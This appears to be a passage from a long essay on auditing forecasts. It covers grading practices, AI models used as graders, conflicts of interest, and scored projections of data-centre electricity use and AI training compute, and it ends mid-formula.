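| Small image-recognition models match the best score with a tenth of the parameters (2021) | A Google model "almost matched" it, with 89.53% against 90.88% | Hit | Partial |
| Agents using a new kind of world model surpass humans in rich games (2021) | Two systems "make progress in this direction" | Hit | Partial |
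| A large AI company acquires or builds a company making chips for running models (2023) | OpenAI's chief was reportedly raising money, and cloud companies were designing chips | Hit | Partial |
| Authorities investigate a generative AI media company for misuse in the 2024 US election (2023) | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial | Miss |

The Google model also had about a fifth of the larger model's parameters, not a tenth. In the third case, a note discloses that the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", despite the rule against editing. The fourth verdict is inconsistent with another from the same year, in which the graders wrote "Not quite yet" about a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model and marked it as a miss.

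Changing these four grades lowers the success rate from 48% to 43%, or from 57% to 54% with half credit. The generous grading makes only a modest difference, which readers can work out because the State of AI Report publishes the reasons for its grades.

A bigger weakness is that the predictions have no probabilities. The authors argue that most of them concern unlikely events, so a hit rate near 50% is better than it looks. But the hits include some safe predictions, such as that competitors would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position. Without probabilities, readers can't tell how much credit each hit deserves.

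People who grade their own forecasts also decide which predictions to count. When the AI Futures Project regraded *AI 2027* for its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure of public interest in AI, which was its biggest miss. This may all be reasonable, and the group disclosed it, but forecasters who change the list of predictions they grade should publish their score on both versions.

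### AI models as graders

In an August 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra scored ten of her own predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She delegated much of the work to a newer kind of grader, the AI models Fable, from Anthropic, and Sol, from OpenAI.

Fable and Sol gave different answers about whether an AI could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it publicly, and Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but recorded the result as unclear. Fable also initially graded a prediction about a coherent four-minute video as met. Asking for evidence was more useful here than asking for a verdict, because when Cotra asked both models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around,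 and she left the prediction open.

The two models agreed that AI could probably make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request, and cited games whose sellers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had done more of the work on those games than the prediction allowed. Two graders who rely on the same advertisements can easily make the same mistake. They can also agree by chance. If each independently marks 80% of predictions as met without looking at any evidence, they will agree on 68% of predictions on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

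Fable had an unusual conflict of interest because one of the predictions was about playing video games, and part of the evidence was that Fable had finished a Pokémon game. A model from a company with no system under test would be a better grader for such a question. Cotra thought AI had clearly met a prediction about writing a publishable mathematics paper until several people replied that AI could produce the proofs but might not explain them well enough.

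AI graders can reread hundreds of old predictions cheaply, which would help with long records that nobody has time to check. They work best when they collect evidence and flag doubtful cases, and a person makes the final decision. Cotra also disclosed the models' settings, including that Sol ran in its fastest mode for part of the conversation because of a payment problem. This could help explain why someone who repeats the exercise gets a different answer.

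### Conflicts of interest

The EIA is legally independent, but Congress and the president decide its budget. The IEA answers to its member governments, and according to Carbon Brief, it revived its Current Policies scenario after pressure from one of them.

AI forecasters often have ties to the companies whose progress they forecast. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the job limited how much he could speculate in public. Some of the data come from interested parties. For its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimate rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. The group argued that the growth rate is informative even if the staff exaggerate, unless the exaggeration is growing too. However, the first figure is a median among heavy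 users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the increase may come from the change in method.

Reviewers in a small field also tend to know one another. Redwood Research thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on its analysis of Anthropic's prediction. Their expertise probably improved it, but people who regularly read each other's drafts may miss the same problems. By contrast, titotal claimed no expertise in AI but found problems that many earlier readers had missed.

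Independent critics can be biased in a different way, because they choose what to examine. titotal checked only one part of *AI 2027*, and the IEA's critics have written far more about solar power than about total energy demand, which the agency projected well. Suppose an agency publishes 20 unrelated series of unbiased forecasts. The chance that five forecasts in a row from a given series miss in the same direction is 1/16, so the chance of finding at least one such series is 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72%. A critic who publishes only that series will make an unbiased agency look biased. Critics should choose the series before calculating the errors, or report how many they looked at.

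### What an auditor should disclose

An outsider who wants to repeat an audit needs the following:

- **The full list of forecasts**, with dated copies of the originals, the rule for choosing which to score and the reason for each exclusion.
- **The outcome data** as the auditor downloaded them.
- **The code and settings** behind every published number and graph, so that nobody mistakes an illustration for a result.
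- **The grading rules**, dated before the outcomes were known, with a reason for every verdict and a note of any change in wording.
- **The exact version and settings of any AI grader**, with the prompts and all its answers, including those that the auditor overruled.
- **Jobs, investments and funding** that could give the auditor or the forecaster a stake in the result, and the names of people who commented on drafts.
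- **The forecaster's reply.** The 1979 audit of the EIA printed letters from the agency's head and from two of the laboratories that it criticized.

Forecasters can't always disclose all their evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that private information pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. Outsiders can't check such information, but a forecaster can publish one forecast that uses it and another that leaves it out. An auditor can then score both, and over several editions readers will see whether the private information helped.

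## A full audit of one series: electricity used by data centres

Energy agencies and AI analysts both project how much electricity data centres will use, so this series is a good one for trying every step of an audit. The projections go back to the 1990s and include some very large overestimates. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), or one billion kilowatt-hours. The world uses a little under 30,000 TWh of electricity a year.

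### Overestimates from 1999 to 2015

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of US electricity and computers of all kinds 13%, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led by Jonathan Koomey checked the estimate item by item and put the internet's share at about 1%. Huber and Mills had assumed, for instance, that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. Later work at the laboratory put the share of all office, network and telecoms equipment at about 3%.

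Their starting estimate was wrong, so the forecast would have failed even if they had predicted growth perfectly. Anyone with a power meter and sales figures could have found the error in 1999, ten years before the date the forecast was for. Mills went on to lead the National Center for Energy Analytics, which criticizes the IEA's oil projections.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a much better baseline. It told Congress in 2007 that data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000, and would use about 107 TWh in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. Lawrence Berkeley later estimated 70 TWh for 2014, with growth of about 4% since 2010. That puts 2011 at around 68 TWh, so the projection was 57% too high. A forecast of no change would have missed by 7 TWh instead of 39, which gives the EPA a skill score of −4.6. The EPA's projection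 was close to the result of the other simple rule, under which use would have kept doubling every six years and reached 109 TWh in 2011.

The EPA also published scenarios in which operators ran their data centres more efficiently. Modest improvements would cut consumption in 2011 by over 20%, and best practice across the industry would cut it by about 45%. Actual consumption was 36% below the central projection, between the two scenarios. Operators did become more efficient, but part of the miss came from their buying fewer servers than expected after the 2008 financial crisis.

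In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, of the telecoms company Huawei, projected that data centres worldwide would use 2,967 TWh in 2030, with a best case of 1,137 TWh and a worst case of 7,933 TWh. They based this largely on the growth of data traffic. Five years later, in *Science*, Eric Masanet and colleagues instead estimated consumption from the equipment inside data centres and found that it had barely risen, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018.

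That result can't show whether Andrae and Edler's projection for 2030 is right, though people often cite it as a refutation. The IEA now expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. If so, Andrae and Edler's expected case will be three times the actual figure, and their best case only 14% above it.

Koomey co-authored the *Science* study and Lawrence Berkeley's later estimates. Much of the evidence against the high projections therefore comes from one small group of researchers, whose counts may contain the same mistakes.

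### How efficiency defeated the high projections

Consumption is the product of two factors that move in opposite directions:

electricity = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing

Masanet and colleagues estimated that computing in data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while the electricity needed for each unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, to roughly 16% of its starting level. Together, these estimates imply that electricity use grew by 6% in eight years (6.5 × 0.163 = 1.06). A forecaster who got the growth in computing right but assumed that efficiency improved by 10% a year would have projected a 2.8-fold increase in electricity use.

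The gains came from newer chips that did more work per watt and software that let one busy server replace several mostly idle ones. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms into huge data centres that waste less power on cooling.

Some of those gains, such as cutting overhead, can happen only once. Engineers measure overhead by dividing a data centre's total power by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024) puts the industry average at about 1.5 to 1.6 in 2023 and Google's at 1.1. The ratio can't fall below 1, so Google can save at most another 9% of its electricity by cutting overhead.

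Forecasters who had learned from earlier overestimates to expect flat consumption soon underestimated it. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. By the laboratory's later estimates, they used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Masanet and colleagues had thought that further efficiency gains could allow the next doubling of computing with hardly any extra electricity, but the IEA's estimate of consumption in 2024 is twice their estimate for 2018.

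Data centres' electricity use has grown in spurts before. It doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022, and growth slowed each time afterwards, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*. A simple growth rule is therefore least accurate just after a spurt, and a "no change" forecast just before one.

AI has made both factors far more extreme. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But newer uses, such as generating video or running an AI agent on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, so forecasters now have to estimate a small difference between two very large trends.

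### The IEA's range for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh of electricity in 2022. For 2026 it gave a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case just over 800 TWh, according to extracts from the report in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The agency was less careful in its official summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, where it named all three uses in one sentence, then wrote that the consumption of "data centres" could exceed 1,000 TWh in 2026.

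Cryptocurrency accounted for about 110 TWh of the 2022 figure and about 160 TWh of the 2026 base case. The estimates that the IEA has published since April 2025 leave it out. They put data centres at about 485 TWh in 2025, and growth of 14% to 17% would take that to around 560 TWh in 2026. An auditor who forgets about cryptocurrency will reach the wrong verdict:

| Comparison for 2026 | IEA range | IEA base case | Likely outcome | Result |
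|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency in the projection only | 620–1,050 TWh | 800 TWh | 560 TWh | Below the whole range; base case 43% too high |
| Cryptocurrency in neither | About 460–890 TWh | 640 TWh | 560 TWh | Inside the range; base case 14% too high |
| Cryptocurrency in both | 620–1,050 TWh | 800 TWh | 720 TWh | Inside the range; base case 11% too high |

Subtracting 160 TWh from both ends of the range is only approximate, because that figure is for the base case. In July 2024, the IEA gave the range without cryptocurrency as 1.5% to 3% of world electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global power demand to rise much faster over 2025-26 than past decade* (2025) reports an IEA forecast of just over 29,000 TWh for total demand in 2026. Those shares of that total are about 435 to 870 TWh, which is close enough to the range obtained by subtraction.

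The last row of the table depends on cryptocurrency's electricity use, which nobody measures well. The EIA started a compulsory survey of US cryptocurrency miners in 2024 but dropped it after a court case. Still, the combined figure would fall below the range only if cryptocurrency used less than 60 TWh in 2026, and the IEA estimated that it used 130 TWh in 2023.

So the range looks sound when compared with a figure that covers the same things. But it was also easy to hit, because any average growth rate between about 9% and 28% a year from 2022 would have ended inside it. The IEA did not say how likely the outcome was to fall within the range.

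The base case was too high partly because it started too high. Without cryptocurrency, the January 2024 estimate for 2022 was 350 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, has consumption growing 12% a year to reach 415 TWh in 2024, which implies about 331 TWh for 2022. Measured in logs, that difference accounts for about two fifths of the likely miss. Overestimating AI was probably not the cause. The IEA had expected AI to use at least ten times as much electricity in 2026 as in 2023, or at least 73 TWh, and AI-focused data centres were already using roughly 150 TWh in 2025. (That second figure includes cooling and other equipment, but servers alone would probably still exceed 73 TWh.)

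### When the definition moves

The regional forecasts in the IEA's January 2024 report also differ in scope from its world total. For 2026, the IEA forecast almost 260 TWh for the United States, around 300 TWh for China and almost 150 TWh for the European Union. These add up to about 700 TWh, which is more than the report's base case of about 640 TWh for the whole world, excluding cryptocurrency.

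The April 2025 figures show how far apart the definitions probably were. The IEA gives regional increases to 2030 in both terawatt-hours and percent, from which the 2024 levels follow:

| Region | January 2024 report | April 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 200 TWh in 2022 | About 185 TWh in 2024 |
| China | 300 TWh in 2026 | About 103 TWh in 2024 |
| European Union, then all of Europe | Just under 100 TWh in 2022 | About 65 TWh in 2024 |

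Taken literally, the figures imply that European consumption fell by a third in two years while the region they cover got larger. Data networks, such as the equipment that runs 5G, probably explain some of the gap. The IEA had named 5G as a major cause of growth in China, and it later warned that its Chinese source might or might not include such networks. *World Energy Outlook 2024* (International Institute of Refrigeration, 2024) reports another IEA estimate for 2022, 240 to 340 TWh worldwide, which excludes networks and cryptocurrency.

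The changes can also look like growth. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* (2024) put data centres' share of the world's electricity use at around 1%. About six months later, the agency estimated their 2024 share at 1.5%. Actual consumption was growing by only 12% a year, so nearly all of the difference must come from better estimates or a changed definition.

Nobody had a reliable record of how much electricity data centres actually used. The IEA reported that estimates of their share of US electricity in 2022 ranged from 1.3% to 4.5%. That range is proportionally wider than the one the agency projected for 2026.

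### The 2025 projection after one year

In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. Steady growth between those two points is 14.7% a year. The following table compares it with two simple rules, using the 12% annual growth of the previous five years:

| Worldwide, in TWh | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA projection, assuming steady growth | 476 | 546 | 718 | 945 |
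| Past growth continues | 465 | 521 | 653 | 819 |
| No change | 415 | 415 | 415 | 415 |
| Outcome | About 485 | – | – | – |

The projection was about 2% too low for 2025. Its skill score is 0.87 against a forecast of no change and 0.55 against a forecast that past growth continues. The IEA described the year's 17% growth as "in line with IEA projections", which is fair.

This was an easy test, though, since the IEA published its projection when more than a quarter of the year had passed. The outcome also isn't independent of the projection. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) explains that the IEA calculates consumption from server shipments, and the projection comes from the same model. If the model assumes 20% too much electricity per server, both figures will be 20% too high and still agree. The match mainly shows that the industry shipped about as many servers as expected.

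Company reports provide a partial check. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's total. That number is partly an estimate, because the IEA worked out Amazon's electricity use from its water use.

Ireland's figures for data centre electricity use come from meter readings. Its data centres used 5.3 TWh in 2022, and in January 2024 the IEA suggested that in a high case this might double by 2026. Ireland's Central Statistics Office measured about 7 TWh in 2024, 10% more than in 2023. Consumption would have to grow 23% a year in 2025 and 2026 to double on time, so the high case now looks unlikely. But Ireland is a small market with restrictions on new grid connections, so its record is a poor guide to markets such as Texas.

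### What the IEA expects to slow down

The IEA has hardly revised its 2030 figure. In April 2026 it raised the figure from 945 to 950 TWh. In November, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reported approximately 1,000 TWh from the new World Energy Outlook. At current growth rates, demand would grow by the extra 50 TWh in about four months. Some of the increase may be rounding, since *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) describes the same outlook as a doubling, and doubling 485 TWh would give 970 TWh. Two small upward revisions are far too few for Nordhaus's test.

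The steady total depends on slower growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres. Their use grew by 50% in 2025, which accounts for about 50 of the 70 TWh that all data centres added. The IEA projects that they will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies average growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

The projection for 2030 depends heavily on which simple rule is used. If total consumption keeps growing at 17% a year, it will reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, close to the IEA's figure. If consumption by AI-focused data centres keeps growing at 50% a year and the rest follow the IEA's path, the total will be about 1,620 TWh. Both rules extend past growth, so an auditor should publish both projections now.

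The agency gives concrete reasons for the slowdown. It expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least late 2027. Analysts estimate that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until then. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten. The IEA also relies on industry projections that annual shipments of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. People can check that assumption every year instead of waiting for 2030.

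Some analysts base their projections on planned projects instead, which can produce very high figures. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, had asked for 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and over 230 by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply to several network operators for the same project, so adding up the requests counts some data centres more than once.

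The IEA's alternative cases cover a surprisingly narrow range. Consumption triples by 2030 to about 1,250 TWh in the highest case and levels off at around 700 TWh in the lowest, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio for the January 2024 range was 1.9, for a date only about half as far ahead. Uncertainty normally grows with the horizon, so either the older range was too wide or the newer one is too narrow.

### Three views of the United States

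Lawrence Berkeley projected in December 2024 that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023, which means growth of 13% to 27% a year. The IEA projected in April 2025 that US consumption would rise from about 185 TWh in 2024 to 425 TWh in 2030. At a steady growth rate, consumption would reach 322 TWh in 2028, just below the bottom of Lawrence Berkeley's range. The two can't both be good central estimates, and actual consumption in 2028 will help us judge between them.

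The IEA's older US forecast may turn out nearly right for 2026 because two errors offset each other. It had consumption growing from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026. The IEA's newer path gives about 244 TWh for 2026, and the low end of Lawrence Berkeley's gives about 255. But assuming steady growth between Lawrence Berkeley's estimates for 2018 and 2023, consumption in 2022 was about 149 TWh. The IEA apparently started about a third too high and then projected less than half the percentage growth that the newer figures imply.

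Banks, consultants and industry analysts disagreed even more. In mid-2024, their projections for data centres' share of US electricity in 2030 ranged from 4% to 10%. Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for 2023 was 4.4%, so the share would have to fall to match the lowest projection.

The EIA's 2026 outlook counts only the electricity used by servers, while the IEA's projection also covers cooling, storage and everything else in the building. The EIA's central case of 445 TWh in 2050 is therefore not directly comparable with the IEA's 425 TWh for 2030. Servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, so the IEA's projection implies about 255 TWh for US servers in 2030. For both projections to be right, server consumption would have to grow by less than 3% a year over the following two decades. Even in the EIA's high-demand case, with 818 TWh in 2050, growth from that 2030 level would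 be only about 6% a year.

### Which verdicts can't be given yet

Data centres' electricity consumption in 2026 is practically certain to fall within the IEA's range. Excluding cryptocurrency, it would have to drop below its 2025 level or grow by more than 80% in one year to end up outside. The base case would require growth of 32%, so it will almost certainly prove too high, but the size of the error won't be known until the IEA publishes its estimate in 2027.

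Andrae and Edler's expected case is almost as clearly too high. For data centres to use 2,967 TWh in 2030, their consumption would have to grow 44% a year from 2025, but the industry can't get enough memory chips or transformers. Their best case would require growth of about 19% a year, which is still possible.

Lawrence Berkeley's range can't be scored until 2029, and the IEA's 2030 projection can't be scored until 2031. The EIA's figures for 2050 can't be checked in time to help anyone making decisions today, but its projections for the next few years can.

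Better measurements may exist by then. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use every year. If enough operators comply, Europe could become the first large region where auditors can compare the IEA's modelled estimates with metered electricity use.

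## Scoring projections of AI compute

The EIA can require energy companies to answer its surveys, but no government publishes comparable statistics on AI compute, and most leading developers don't disclose how much they use to train a model. Anyone scoring a projection of AI compute therefore has to compare it with another estimate, usually one from Epoch AI.

Scoring a projection of AI compute also requires distinguishing three quantities: the compute that goes into a single training run; all the compute that a company uses for research, training and serving customers; and the world's stock of AI chips. They grow at different rates, so a projection can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

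### How Epoch AI estimates compute

The best estimates of the compute used in a single training run come from the design of the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and learning from the result takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so training it took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23, operations (FLOP).

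Companies rarely publish those details now, so analysts often work from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, or about 3 × 10^25 if they ran at half. When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to find models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. This is the weakest method, because a good score may come from better algorithms rather than more compute.

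To estimate the world's stock of AI compute, Epoch AI adds up chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's theoretical 8-bit performance with that of an Nvidia H100. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Over three years, that range compounds to between 20-fold and 69-fold growth.

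Even the current size of the stock depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from May, estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Because data centres need time to install chips, it estimates that only about 16 million were operating by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

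Estimates for individual companies are wider still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
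| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and outsiders have to guess how many go to the labs rather than to cloud customers or to ranking posts and advertisements.

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its total electric power over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from these figures, then checks the result against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and the two methods roughly agree. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal memo by OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

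For the largest sites, Epoch AI also uses satellite images and permits to track power capacity and construction.

### OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months

The most famous trend in AI compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go.

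OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough economic incentive, but warned that cost and physics would eventually limit it, and that past trends couldn't show when. Because OpenAI didn't give a dated forecast, extending the line to 2025 tests the trend as a forecasting rule rather than OpenAI's claims.

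The largest known training run of 2025 was for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July. Epoch AI puts it at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The extended trend is far above that, but how far depends on where the line starts:

| Starting point | Trend's figure for July 2025 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017: about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | +4.7 |
| A trendline fitted later, at the end of 2021: about 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | +3.0 |

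The second line is a trend fitted by researchers at Georgetown University, and it passes below AlphaGo Zero by a factor of about fifty. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, so a forecaster who starts there treats an exceptional year as typical. Rounding the growth rate also affects the projection. Doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5-fold a year, but OpenAI also described it as roughly tenfold, and over almost eight years the two rates give results that differ by a factor of three.

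Extending the trend did about as badly as assuming no growth in AI training compute after AlphaGo Zero, which gives a log error of −3.5. A forecaster who used the range formula from the earlier section, with yearly shocks of 0.5 and five years of data, would have allowed for an error of about 30-fold either way, but the smaller of the two actual errors was nearly a thousandfold.

### The warnings that the trend was unaffordable

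In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at the rate OpenAI reported would soon cost too much. A later note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten, so the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

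Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, used Google's prices for renting AI chips to estimate what the trend would cost. At the end of 2021, the largest model would cost over $450 million. In May 2023, the cost would pass the $13.25 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass US GDP. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

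Their conclusion hardly depended on the exact prices. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, which is faster than in the previous decade, the date for overtaking the US economy would move only from June 2026 to May 2027. Their estimate of chip supply was rough, and they said it was probably too high. But if a quantity doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in the estimated limit changes the date it is reached by only about a year. So a forecaster can often say that very fast growth must stop soon without knowing much about what will stop it.

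They correctly predicted that the trend would break. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, so actual spending took until 2025 to reach roughly the level that the trend implied for 2021. A training run that matched their trendline in July 2025 would have occupied every AI chip operating at the end of that year for almost three years.

The two researchers also advised policymakers that future progress would probably depend much more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. That advice has held up less well. They expected compute to keep growing, though more slowly, but it grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year. The cost of the largest known run rose about a hundredfold. A reader who took "this trend must break" to mean that the growth was nearly over would have been further off than the researchers were.

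### Four to five times a year

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom worked at Epoch AI, published a longer record of training compute. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gives their main result, that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before deep learning took off and every six months afterward, which is fourfold growth a year.

Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, a log error of −0.1. This overstates the rate's accuracy, because the estimate came out almost two years after GPT-3. Extending it from Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021 that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, gives a log error of −0.8. The largest models had grown slowly between GPT-3 and Gopher, so a projection from Gopher builds in a slow period, just as one from AlphaGo Zero builds in an exceptional one.

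Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a separate trend to the largest models, whose training compute doubled only about every ten months. Extrapolating this trend from GPT-3 gives less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. The trend for notable models in general predicted the largest run better, probably because the trend for the largest models was based on few models and a short period.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading language models was growing four to five times a year. Starting from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, that rate gives between 5 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, a log error of 0.0 to +0.2. These errors are too small to mean much, because the GPT-4 estimate alone could be off by a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three even when it knew a model's design. Epoch AI also made its estimate when about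 half of the period had passed.

The longer record supports a similar rate. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012. Less than 13 years later, Grok 4 took a billion times as much, which is about fivefold growth a year. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time described only the half of this period when growth was faster.

### What the largest run would cost

Other forecasters projected the price of the largest training run. In Bio Anchors, written in 2020, Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025. Two years later, specialists and experienced forecasters answered similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance that the 2025 price would exceed about $70 million.

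Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less.

| Forecast for 2025 | Miss in dollars | Percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: $1 billion | +$500 million | 100% | +0.3 |
| Tournament's upper estimate: $70 million | −$430 million | 86% | −0.9 |

The tournament's upper estimate was too low by a factor of seven, while Cotra's projection was too high by a factor of two. Percentage error again favours the lower of the two, but log error ranks Cotra's projection as more accurate. The tournament's central forecast was even lower than its upper estimate.

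The ranking doesn't depend much on the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra's figure is closer in log terms as long as the most expensive run cost more than about $265 million. Cotra meant to include unreleased models, which outsiders may never hear about, so the most expensive run could have cost more than $500 million.

Cotra's forecasts for earlier dates look worse. Cotra forecast a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, but GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million. Cotra thought secret or commercial models might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, which could close the gap, but nobody has confirmed that such a model existed. In 2022, Cotra lowered the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025, so an auditor should score the 2022 forecast separately.

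The tournament took place in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but OpenAI was already training GPT-4 that year, at a cost later estimated at $50 million to $100 million. The forecasters' figures for 2024 were probably out of date within months. Putting the tournament's figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Bio Anchors moves its median date from about 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending is the biggest reason.

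### *AI 2027*'s compute predictions

The compute predictions behind *AI 2027* are easier to score because they cover all three quantities. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, starts with the world's stock of chips, then estimates the share that the leading company will use and how much of that share will go into each training run.

Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The log error is −0.05 against Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold and +0.05 against its estimate of 16 million operating. The error is small because two larger errors partly cancelled. Dean started from too high a stock at the end of 2024 (8.5 million, when Epoch AI's later figures imply about 6.7 million) and projected too little growth in 2025 (2.1-fold, when the stock roughly tripled).

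The second error may now be the larger one. Epoch AI finds that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate the stock will reach about 52 million at the end of this year, compared with Dean's 40 million.

The prediction for the leading company was also close. Dean expected it to have about 9% of the world's stock in late 2025, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. The spending forecast shows why claims need a proper record, because two of Dean's tables give different figures for the leading company's 2025 compute spending, $12.5 billion and $16 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion, so the forecast was either 22% too low or exactly right, depending on the table.

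Dean projected a training run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. AI Futures Project's own review that month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run a possible exception. Its best guess, which it stressed was very uncertain, was that no training run had been substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was still the record, the second projection was eight times too high, a log error of +0.9.

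Because Dean published each factor, the source of this error is easy to find:

largest run = world stock × company's share × share of its compute in one run × time

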